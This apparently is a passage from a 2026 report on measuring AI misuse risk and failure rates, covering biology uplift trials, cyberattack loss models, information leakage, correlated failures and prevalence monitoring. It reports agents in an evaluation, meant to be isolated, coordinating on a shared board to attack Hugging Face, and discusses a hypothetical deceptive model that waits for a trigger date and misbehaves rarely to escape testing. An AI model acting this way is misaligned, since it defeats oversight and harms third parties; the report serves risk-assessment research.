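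Notebooks from the trial showed that only 29 people had used a workable plan in their last attempt. The success rate for the practical work may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. The models in the trial had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same errors. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn biosecurity professionals against relying too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

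AI helped far more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores.

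Only 57 people took part. Ten, who had no scientific background, alternated between working with and without AI, while the other 47 usually did one task each. The AI models often scored higher on their own than novices using them did, so more skilled users might have gained more. The study is also relevant to $E(r)$, the delay that safeguards cause, because 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed even though the models had their safeguards on.

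The interval for computer tasks begins at 2.63 and the one for laboratory work ends at 2.62, so they narrowly miss overlapping. The studies measured different things, but knowledge is plausibly easier to supply than practical skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, also compares the two studies and suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous experience changed the effect of AI, but nearly all of their participants were beginners.

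Amazon's study was much larger, with 527 participants across the four fields. Gupta and colleagues compared people who used the model from the start with people who did not. A third group wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. An improvement counted as material only if it appeared in both comparisons, was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and covered at least 10% of the scoring scale. Amazon added safeguards after the radiological result, and the model then passed a second round of tests.

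This rule makes false alarms unlikely, but a safety limit is mainly meant to prevent missed dangers. A small, noisy study is less likely to find a significant effect, so a developer could pass more easily by testing fewer people. The specification at the start would instead require the developer to show with 95% confidence that uplift is below the limit. The upper end of the confidence interval would then have to be below the limit, so a small study would make passing harder.

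Trials also take longer than companies usually allow between finishing a model and releasing it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an article on lessons from the laboratory trial, written by one of the trial's senior authors. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which companies launched four new frontier models. The article proposes a separate series of about two trials a year to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. It also notes that trials may underestimate what AI can do for people who have had longer to learn how to use it. In this trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture of their work.

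### Models of cyberattacks

Trials of this kind say nothing about how many people will attempt an attack. Cybercrime offers more evidence on that than biological terrorism does, because it happens every day, though many victims keep quiet and failed attacks often go unrecorded. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model calculates the expected loss in a year as

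$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}.$$

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step of the attack, given that the previous step was completed. In this model, unlike that of Clymer and colleagues, AI can change all four factors. Because the factors are multiplied, modest changes to each can have a large combined effect. If AI raised each factor by 50%, the expected loss would be about five times as high.

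The researchers, several of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, first estimated each factor without AI, using case studies and reports on past attacks. They then asked nine cybersecurity experts how the factors would change if attackers had an AI able to solve particular test problems. The experts gave estimates, discussed them and revised them. This took so long that the experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. To compare all nine scenarios, the researchers used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they prompted to answer as five different experts.

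For the one scenario that people also estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's. The average of the human estimates was above the middle half of the distribution, so a minority of very high values strongly affected the expected loss.

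In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 increased the expected loss. It reduced the expected loss in the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Part of that reduction is probably an artefact, because the baseline estimates allowed for rare, very large losses and Claude often replaced those estimates with narrower ranges. This lowered the average even where AI made little difference. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

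### Modelled estimates or direct judgement

In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI argues that companies should estimate risk in numbers, even uncertain ones, rather than just ask experts whether a model is safe enough to release, because outsiders cannot challenge an estimate that nobody has written down. According to SaferAI, early risk estimates for nuclear plants were also poor, but publishing them exposed the methods to criticism, and engineers learned a great deal about how reactors fail as they improved those methods.

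The laboratory trial provided an unusual test of direct judgement. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict them. The group included 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in many fields. The median predictions for completing the core tasks were:

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
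|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew most about the work, predicted the success rates least accurately. But their predictions imply that AI would make success 1.33 times as likely, which is closer to the trial's pooled estimate of 1.42 than the superforecasters' ratio of 2. An expert can therefore be badly wrong about how hard a task is and still have a reasonable idea of how much AI helps. A model with separate inputs for the success rates with and without AI would show this, unlike a single overall judgement.

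Direct estimates of the final risk varied widely. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. After 65 of the forecasters learned the results of the trial, their estimates moved closer together and their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a sensible direction given the evidence.

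Using a model does not remove this uncertainty, because experts still supply most of its inputs. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends that experts choose broad bands, such as one in 1,000 to one in 100, when data is scarce. If each of four factors could lie anywhere in a tenfold band, their product could vary by a factor of 10,000. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the likely range would be closer to a factor of 100.

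Neither approach yet has a record of accurate forecasts of AI misuse, but models are more useful for finding out what people disagree about. Two experts who estimate the risk at 0.01% and 1% can argue at length without learning why they differ. If they fill in the same model, they may find that they agree about the technology and disagree only about how many people would try to use it, which is a question for criminologists.

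### When harmless answers add up

The uplift model depends on experts being able to write a representative list of harmful requests, which is difficult when individually harmless answers can add up to dangerous knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues therefore propose measuring what a person learns from a whole set of answers.

Let $q$ be a question whose correct answer $a^*$ the person should not learn from the system, and let $h$ be the information gathered in all the exchanges. If $p(a^*\mid q)$ is the probability that the person gives to the correct answer beforehand and $p(a^*\mid h,q)$ the probability afterwards, the impermissible information leakage is

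$$\mathrm{IIL} = p(a^*\mid h,q)\,\log\frac{p(a^*\mid h,q)}{p(a^*\mid q)}.$$

The logarithm measures how much more likely the correct answer now seems to the person. The factor in front gives more weight to cases where the person ends up fairly sure of it. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first counts 100 times as much.

Suppose a violent man wants to know which of eight towns that seem equally likely his former wife has moved to. Three ordinary facts about the towns each rule out half of the remaining possibilities. Any one fact alone raises the probability of the right town from 12.5% to 25% and leaks 0.25 bits. Together they raise it to 100% and leak 3 bits. Someone who judged the three facts separately would count only 0.75 bits, a quarter of the total leakage.

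Glukhov and colleagues' information censorship criterion limits the expected leakage over a bounded number of exchanges. A system can meet it by withholding answers at random, more often when an answer could leak more. If an answer would leak 2 bits and the limit is 0.5 bits, the system can give it at most a quarter of the time, assuming that a refusal reveals nothing.

If one person in a million who asks the question means harm, this protection also denies the 999,999 honest users an answer three times out of four. Glukhov and colleagues prove that every mechanism that meets their criterion involves some trade-off between safety and usefulness, because the same information serves both honest and malicious users.

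A developer would also have to know which facts to protect and what each person already knew, and it can rarely know what people already knew. The measure also ignores severity, so 3 bits about a surprise party count as much as 3 bits about a weapon. To turn a leakage limit into a limit on uplift, someone would have to estimate how much the extra knowledge raises the chance of a successful attack. The laboratory trial suggests that the increase can be much smaller than people would expect from the quality of the answers.

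## When failures are linked or the pattern of use changes

Last month's failure rate is a good guide to next month's harm if failures are independent and conversations keep coming from the same distribution. Most of the calculations so far assume at least one of these. If failures share a cause, the bad days can get far worse while the average stays the same. The average itself changes when people change how they use the system.

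### Services with the same average

Suppose a service has $n$ conversations and each fails with probability $p$. The variance of the total number of failures $N$ is the sum of the $n$ individual variances, each $p(1-p)$, plus a covariance for every ordered pair of conversations. If any two outcomes have correlation $\rho$, there are $n(n-1)$ such terms, each $\rho\,p(1-p)$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(N) = n\,p(1-p)\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big].$$

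*Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* (Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, 2008) gives an equivalent formula and mentions its use for loans that default together.

Because $n$ is so large, even a tiny correlation between failures matters. With a billion conversations a day and a failure rate of one in ten million, the daily total averages 100 failures, with a standard deviation of 10 if failures are independent. A correlation of one in a billion doubles the variance, and a correlation of one in a million raises the standard deviation to 316. Even with the larger correlation, learning that one conversation failed raises the probability that any other one failed only from 1 to 11 in ten million.

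Correlation of this kind arises when each day has its own failure rate $Q$ and conversations fail independently at that day's rate. The correlation is then $\mathrm{Var}(Q)/[p(1-p)]$. Here are three services that all average 100 failures a day:

| | Steady service | Service with rare faults | Service that fails all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily failure rate | always 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 on one day in 10,000, otherwise zero | 100% on one day in 10 million, otherwise zero |
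| Correlation $\rho$ | 0 | about 0.001 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of daily failures | 10 | 10,000 | 316,000 |
| Failures on a bad day | about 130 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Chance of a year without failures | practically zero | 96% | 99.996% |

The mean is $np$, which does not contain $\rho$, so a limit on the mean treats all three services alike.

Testing before release can even favour the more dangerous systems. If a developer runs 30 million test conversations in one day, the service that fails at a steady rate has only a 5% chance of showing no failures. The service that fails only on rare bad days has a 99.99% chance, because the test will almost certainly fall on a good day. All 30 million conversations share one day's conditions, so they count as only one observation of whatever causes the bad days.

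The specification at the start sets a separate limit for each quarter, which helps a little. A bad day on the second service would push that quarter's failures to about 110 times the limit. But the service would have no failures in 99% of quarters, so a regulator would usually learn of the problem only after a million harmful responses.

The case for preferring the steady service, even if its long-run number of failures is no lower, is that people can cope with scattered failures more easily. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that more than 1,500 of Waymo's robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The cars can handle dark traffic signals, and Waymo's *Autonomously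 navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But they sometimes request confirmation first, and the blackout produced so many requests at once that responses fell behind.

Linked failures are also a problem for insurers. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon. He thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's faulty agent, but not a thousand losses at once from a failure in a model or service that all the companies shared.

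### Copies that fail or act together

Every copy of a model has the same weights, so an input that makes one copy fail will often make the others fail too. Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee, Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, used simulations in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) to calculate how much capital per agent would cover recoverable losses 99% of the time. A single agent needed $2,245. With 256 independent agents, the figure fell to $153 each because losses partly averaged out. With 256 agents on a shared model, it fell only to $782. The parameters are invented, but the variance formula explains the pattern. If each agent fails with probability $p$ and the correlation between any two agents' failures is $\rho$, the variance of the average failure rate falls towards $\rho\,p(1-p)$ rather than zero as the number of agents $n$ grows.

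Buying models from several companies may do less to prevent linked failures than it seems. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies had more strongly correlated errors than two weaker models from the same company. When market information was misleading, these shared errors pushed prices five to seven times further off target than random noise did. It is not yet known whether the same happens outside simulated markets.

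Copies can also influence each other. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to keep them isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them used a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. One agent set up the board on the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 had joined within a few hours. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 700 were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

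The agents also divided the work. While it was active, one coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to that agent. Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. The counts are uncertain because the records were incomplete and the investigators used often unreliable AI tools to read most of them.

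A failure rate measured on one isolated agent would miss this, since an isolated agent has nobody to join. Suppose each agent that joins an attack leads $R$ others to join, on average. One initial failure then produces

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

failures in total, as long as $R$ is below 1. That is two failures when $R$ is 0.5 and 100 when $R$ is 0.99. At 1 or above, the formula no longer applies and an attack can keep growing until it runs out of agents. A small change in how easily agents can communicate could therefore have a much larger effect on the total than a small change in how each behaves alone.

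### People who respond to the system

ARC points out that users often get past a model's safeguards soon after release. Once someone finds a weakness, other people can exploit it too.

Suppose one person finds a wording that produces a harmful answer half the time and uses it ten times a day. This causes about five failures a day, well within a limit of 100. If use of the wording doubles daily, it causes 160 failures on the sixth day and about 41,000 on the fourteenth, even though neither the model nor the elicitation probability of any input has changed. The earlier bound for changes in use gives no protection, because it depends on how many times more common an input becomes, and almost nobody had typed this one before. Replay studies found only small effects from changed inputs, but they measured ordinary traffic from one model version to the next.

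People also check a system less when it works well. Suppose an assistant makes a dangerous error in one answer out of 1,000 and its users catch 90% of them, so one answer in 10,000 does harm. An update halves the error rate, but users come to trust the assistant and catch only half of its errors. Answers now do harm one time in 4,000, two and a half times as often as before, even though the harmful-output rate has halved.

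Attacks can also cause models that multiply average factors, such as the cyberattack models described earlier, to underestimate losses. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, an attack makes harmful actions more likely, makes the damage harder to undo and increases the number of accounts or records that an action can reach. Multiplying the averages of these factors gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the actual expected loss in the simulation is $1,775 because the factors tend to be high together. Attacks occur in 3% of all sessions but in 98% of the worst 1%.

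### A model that waits for an opportunity

In *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton (2025), a researcher at ARC, gives the example of a model that looks for clues to the current year in everything it reads. The model behaves exactly as its developers want until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different.

Past frequency is no help in this case. Let $w$ be the probability that testers give to the possibility that a model is waiting in this way, and suppose that otherwise it is harmless. Both kinds of model would produce a clean record before 2032, so after $n$ clean conversations the probability is

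$$\frac{w \times 1}{w \times 1 + (1-w) \times 1} = w.$$

Three million clean conversations, or three trillion, leave it exactly where it was.

More testing does help against a model that misbehaves at random with a small, constant probability, though perhaps not enough. If that probability is one in ten billion per conversation, a test of 100 million conversations has a 99% chance of finding no failures, but a service with a billion conversations a day would have one about every ten days. ARC notes that a deceptive model could get through training by misbehaving this rarely and at random, since models usually spend much longer in use than in training.

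Testers could try to expose a model that would start misbehaving in 2032 by showing it newspaper articles with altered dates, but a capable model would probably detect inconsistencies. Hilton suggests randomizing the details that testers cannot get right, such as the name of the president. Some rare combination of details might then make the model act as if it were 2032, and testers could try to estimate the probability of this from the model's internals without finding the combination.

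The trigger might also be something that testers cannot produce. ARC gives the example of a solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model expects someone to solve in the future. If the model never mistakes anything else for the solution, no ordinary test will expose it. If it makes that mistake in one test out of a million on average, a million tests have a 63% chance of exposing it. These examples are thought experiments about what a deceptive model could do, not reports of models in use. They matter most for a model that can recognize its opportunity and could do great harm when it comes.

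### When a few events do most of the harm

Even a stable failure rate says little about expected harm if a few failures are vastly worse than the rest. A common way to describe such heavy-tailed harm is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a failure's severity $L$ exceeds $y$ is

$$\Pr(L > y) = y^{-a}, \qquad y \ge 1.$$

The mean is $a/(a-1)$ when $a$ is above 1, and failures worse than $y$ contribute a share $y^{1-a}$ of it.

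If $a$ is 1.1, the mean severity is 11. One failure in 1,000 is worse than 534, and these failures account for 53% of the expected harm. A developer who studied 1,000 failures would have a 37% chance of seeing none of them. Even the average of a million recorded failures would usually be too low, because 28% of the expected harm comes from failures beyond the one-in-a-million level. If $a$ is 2, failures worse than the one-in-1,000 level contribute only 3% of the expected harm, and a million failures would usually give a good estimate of the mean. If $a$ is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and a limit on expected harm makes sense only if something caps the damage.

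Nobody has enough data on serious AI incidents to estimate $a$. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) shows mathematically that a system which changes abruptly at some threshold could produce Pareto-like losses, but does not test this on real systems.

### Limits on large total losses

A specification can limit bad days directly, for example by allowing at most a one-in-100,000 chance that a day has more than 10,000 failures. The service with rare faults would not meet this limit. The steady service would, and so would the service that fails all at once, because it has a bad day only once in ten million days.

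A limit on conditional value at risk, the average over the worst share of outcomes, would catch it. Over the worst one in 100,000 days, the steady service averages about 150 failures, the service with rare faults a million, and the service that fails all at once ten million. Similarly, in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, enough safeguards brought the 99th percentile of losses below a limit of $2,500 per session, but the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions never fell below that limit.

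Such a limit has to cover the whole service. When Nagaraj and Lee raised the correlation between sessions from 0.55 to 0.80, none of their limits detected the change, because each applied to one session at a time.

It is harder to show that a service meets the limit. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that bad days are rarer than one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean days, or 82 years. Reliability engineers face this problem with power plants and other systems that have backup components. According to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), they generally have a lot of information about how often a component fails and very little about how often several fail together. Instead of relying on counts of clean days, a developer would have to rely on knowledge of what causes linked failures. For instance, if no update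 ever reaches more than 1% of conversations on its first day, a faulty one can cause at most ten million failures that day on a service with a billion conversations a day.

### Bounds over a class of attackers

A developer can also plan for the worst attacker in a stated class instead of an average one. If $A$ is a model of an attacker's behaviour and $c(A)$ is what that behaviour costs the attacker, the requirement is

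$$\max_{A:\; c(A) \le C}\; \mathbb{E}_A[\text{harm}] \;\le\; B.$$

This approach no longer assumes that attackers will keep behaving as they did last year, and it also shows what to test. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, raising one danger at a time, such as the frequency of attacks or the reach of each action, usually exceeded only some of the limits. A campaign that raised all the dangers moderately exceeded every limit, by factors of 1.5 to 2.3.

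The bound covers only what is in the chosen class. When Nagaraj and Lee calculated the cheapest adequate set of safeguards, they left the coordinated campaign out of the class because its cost exceeded their cutoff, so their solution has no guarantee against the attack they had found most damaging. AI may also make such campaigns cheaper, so a cutoff that was cautious one year might not be the next. Nor does a cutoff on attack costs account for a model that waits for its own opportunity to cause harm, since that requires no attacker.

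### Gradual release

A third approach is to limit how much can go wrong before the developer notices and responds. Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, gives a mathematical version in *Low stakes alignment*. Let $s$ be the most harm that any one decision can do, $k$ the number of decisions a system makes before its developer can retrain it on the results, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as people would want, below a constant times

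$$s\,k\,\sqrt{T}.$$

If $T$ grows a hundredfold, the bound grows only tenfold, so the average loss per decision shrinks. Inputs can keep changing, because the system eventually adapts to each change and does limited damage in the meantime. The proof covers simple learning problems but not neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. The proof also assumes that the developer can judge how good each decision was.

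Releasing a system to a few users at first reduces $k$, the number of decisions made before a correction. This works well against a weakness that spreads. In the earlier example, blocking the harmful wording after three days instead of two weeks reduces the number of failures from about 82,000 to 35. The simulation by Clymer and colleagues showed that when attacks take months to prepare, developers have time to respond even if the safeguards suddenly fail.

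Gradual release gives much less protection against rare faults or a model that starts misbehaving only after a certain date. A 30-day trial has only a 0.3% chance of including a bad day that comes once in 10,000 days. A model that misbehaves only from 2032 onward would pass any trial that ends before then. When a single decision could kill a million people, $s$ is so large that the bound is useless even if $k$ is 1.

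### Rates for some harms and guarantees for others

Several researchers would therefore treat recoverable and catastrophic harms differently. ARC calls behaviour catastrophic if it "must never occur in the real world". Destroying all life on Earth is catastrophic in this sense, while a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but not catastrophic. Christiano similarly divides the alignment problem into low-stakes settings, where only average behaviour over long periods matters, and high-stakes settings, where a few decisions could do irreversible damage. In *Low stakes alignment*, he proposes this as a way to organize research, not as a rule for releasing products, and admits that the low-stakes part is much easier to define.

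Nagaraj and Lee come closer to a rule, arguing that a company can budget for expected harm but needs safeguards rather than financial reserves against anything worse. For irreversible harm, they accept only prevention as a safeguard. In their simulation, human review cut the chance of a large irreversible transfer to 6.6 in 10,000 sessions, which met a limit of one in 1,000. At that rate, a million sessions a year would still produce about 660 such transfers. They conclude that a per-session probability limit is not a real safeguard and that designers should make the action impossible.

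The arithmetic is a stronger objection to that particular limit than to limits in general. At the same volume, a limit of one in a billion would allow one such transfer every thousand years. The stronger argument is that review could never achieve such a low rate. But Nagaraj and Lee's formal proof that prevention is necessary assumes that review cannot stop an irreversible action. Their cheapest adequate design also blocks only about 99.1% of the irreversible actions. If the other 0.9% were as likely as the rest, the highest attack rate they considered would still lead to about 50 irreversible events in a million sessions.

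A worst-case requirement is easiest to meet when ordinary software controls the action. A payment system that rejects every transfer above $50,000 works equally well however many agents use it, and will still work years later. Dangerous advice has no equivalent control, because a filter would have to recognize it in any wording. A requirement that the model itself never fail usually has to be restated as a very low probability of failure over a deliberately broad range of inputs. Hilton argues that such tiny probabilities are worth studying because they can rise sharply when the inputs change.

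The line between the two categories can also move. One company can recover from a wrong payment, but if a thousand companies make the same mistake within an hour, their insurers could fail. Harm can also build up slowly. Christiano describes a world in which every big change takes thousands of small steps, so no single decision has high stakes. *Low stakes alignment* warns that things could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people cannot understand what each step does. A rate limit that counts each step separately might register no failure.

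## Measuring rates after release and acting on them

Gradual release protects people only if the developer notices when something goes wrong. To keep a service within a population-level limit, someone has to continue sampling and grading real conversations and have a plan in case the rate rises.

### Sampling live traffic

Social media companies have measured rates like this for years, under the name of prevalence. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system at Pinterest, a site where people save and share images. For each policy, it estimates the share of a day's views that went to content breaking that policy. If item $j$ had $C_j$ views, and $Y_j$ is 1 if it breaks the policy and 0 otherwise, prevalence is

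$$\theta = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}.$$

The formula counts a harmful post once for each view, so a post that nobody sees adds nothing. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, so for chatbots the formula reduces to the harmful-output rate.

A purely random sample would contain very few violations, so Pinterest samples items more often if they have many views or a high risk score from its safety models. It then weights each sampled item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, which cancels out the uneven sampling. The risk scores affect only which items enter the sample. A language model decides whether each item breaks the policy, and people grade a random part of the sample to check the model. If the risk scores are poor, the estimate is still right on average but less precise.

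Sampling risky conversations more heavily can improve precision less than the number of failures found would suggest. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 failures in a billion conversations, and a filter marks a million conversations as risky, including 8,000 of the failures. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain one failure on average. If the developer instead samples 10,000 conversations from the risky group and 90,000 from the rest, it can expect about 80 failures. But the margin of error only halves, because the other 2,000 failures are spread across the remaining 999 million conversations. The sample from that group will probably contain none of them, and each one it does contain adds about 11,000 to the estimated number of failures.

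Dobi and colleagues found something similar in a simulation, where sampling by risk score made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Relying on the score much more heavily made the interval wider than ignoring the score did.

Conversations with a chatbot are also more private than posts on a social network. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio, a tool that lets Anthropic study patterns of use without publishing or routinely reading users' messages. A language model rates each conversation and describes the relevant behaviour. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarizes each group, so researchers can work from totals and summaries. But they cannot easily look up a surprising case to check whether the model rated it correctly.

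### Prevalence on social media

Facebook (2019) compared prevalence to air quality, which regulators assess by measuring how much of the air consists of a pollutant such as nitrogen dioxide. YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, the share of video views that go to videos YouTube should have removed. It leaves out spam and livestreams. The figures below come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) and Google's *Transparency Report*:

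| Platform and content | Earlier share of views | Later share of views |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, nudity and sexual activity | 0.10–0.11% (late 2025) | 0.07–0.08% (spring 2026) |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | 0.15–0.16% (late 2025) | 0.20–0.21% (spring 2026) |
| Instagram, violent and graphic content | 0.09–0.10% (late 2025) | 0.14–0.15% (spring 2026) |
| YouTube, all violations except spam | 0.63–0.72% (late 2017) | 0.08–0.09% (late 2024) |

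Meta attributes the rise in violent content to events in the world, which a limit on prevalence would not excuse unless it said so.

Some changes in a measured rate come from changes in how it is measured. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed this to new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. It also announced that later reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. The fall in nudity on Facebook, which Meta credits to better enforcement, may therefore partly reflect the new method.

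A change in the rules has the same effect. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, a stricter policy on online gambling slightly raised the violative view rate in early 2025 because some previously acceptable videos now counted as violations. YouTube's confidence intervals cover neither kind of change. They account for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*. An enforceable limit would need a fixed policy and grader, or a requirement to regrade old samples whenever either changes. Pinterest periodically regrades its old samples for this reason.

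### Published rates for AI assistants

The best-known figures for a chatbot come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They estimate how many people show signs of distress or unhealthy attachment in a given week. The conversion to people uses ChatGPT's audience at the time, about 800 million a week:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages |
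|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the same numbers of people for the first two rows. If the shares had stayed the same, the 1.2 billion users in September 2026 would include 840,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million in each of the other groups. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

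OpenAI gave no sample size or confidence interval and warned that the estimates might change substantially. False alarms by the grader could account for much of a rate as low as 0.01%. The columns also use different definitions, since the suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs, while the figure for messages also includes implicit ones.

These rates measure distress among users, not how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI estimated that recent updates had cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%, but it published only the relative change. It has since measured bad responses more directly. According to Sheahan and Carroll, the categories it tracks include mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and it uses at least about 200,000 real conversations per model.

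Williams and colleagues put GPT-5.4's rate of help with violent wrongdoing at 15.9 per 100,000 replies. That is roughly 1,600 times the example limit of one in ten million used throughout this report, but OpenAI's category may include much less serious help than the example does.

Anthropic's study covered 1.5 million conversations on its consumer service, Claude.ai, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that should reflect their values. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

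The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a user's delusion about a government plot. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. With that many cases, random sampling error is about 0.004 percentage points either way. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

At 100 million conversations a day, a round number the paper uses for illustration, a rate of 0.076% would be 76,000 affected conversations a day. The number of people affected could be lower, because the study counted conversations rather than people. The 532,000 affected conversations in a week might involve 532,000 different people, or the same 76,000 people every day.

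The grader, Opus, adds more uncertainty than the sampling does. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but one level separates "moderate" from "severe". If moderate cases were ten times as common as severe ones and the grader rated 5% of the moderate cases as severe, the measured rate of severe cases would be inflated by half. The initial filter also removed about one in ten of the relevant conversations.

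The average combines very different rates across subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use.

User complaints can't replace random sampling as a way to measure rates. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to conversations in general. At Pinterest, the prevalence of harmful content was only weakly related to confirmed user reports.

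### From a measured rate to an alarm

Pinterest alerts an engineer when a weekly average changes by more than a set amount. For one policy area, where it labels 50,000 items a day, it can typically detect a change of 6%. The method is much less sensitive when failures are rare. If a developer expects one failure in each day's sample, the formula that Dobi and colleagues use implies that the developer could reliably detect a week-to-week rise only if it were at least about 150%.

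Suppose an assistant normally fails in one conversation in 100,000, and the developer grades 100,000 random conversations a day without mistakes. The developer finds one failure a day on average, or two if the rate doubles. An alarm that goes off on any day with four or more failures would detect the doubling after about a week on average. Even if the rate never changed, the alarm would have an 83% chance of going off at least once in a 91-day quarter.

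A sequential test allows the developer to check every day without this problem. It compares how likely each day's result would be at the doubled rate and at the normal rate. For a day with $k$ failures, the ratio of these probabilities is

$$\frac{e^{-2}\,2^k/k!}{e^{-1}\,1^k/k!} = \frac{2^k}{e}.$$

A day without failures gives a ratio of 0.37, and a day with four gives 5.9. The developer multiplies the daily ratios together and raises an alarm if the product reaches 20. If the true rate is one in 100,000 or lower, the chance of an alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs. If the rate is two in 100,000 from the first day, the alarm typically takes about nine days.

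This suits the period just after a release but not permanent monitoring, because a good record slows the alarm. After 30 normal days, the product would typically be about one in 10,000, and a doubling would take over three weeks longer to detect. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which dates from the 1960s, avoids this by allowing for a change on any day. It starts with a score of zero and updates it each day:

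$$S_t = (1 + S_{t-1})\,\frac{2^{k_t}}{e}.$$

While the rate is normal, the ratio averages 1, so the score rises by one a day on average. An alarm set at 1,000 therefore goes off falsely no more than once in 1,000 days on average. The time it takes to detect a real doubling depends on how many conversations the developer grades:

| Conversations graded a day | Failures found a day, before and after | Approximate time to detect the doubling |
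|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 and 0.2 | three months |
| 100,000 | 1 and 2 | two weeks |
| 1 million | 10 and 20 | two or three days |

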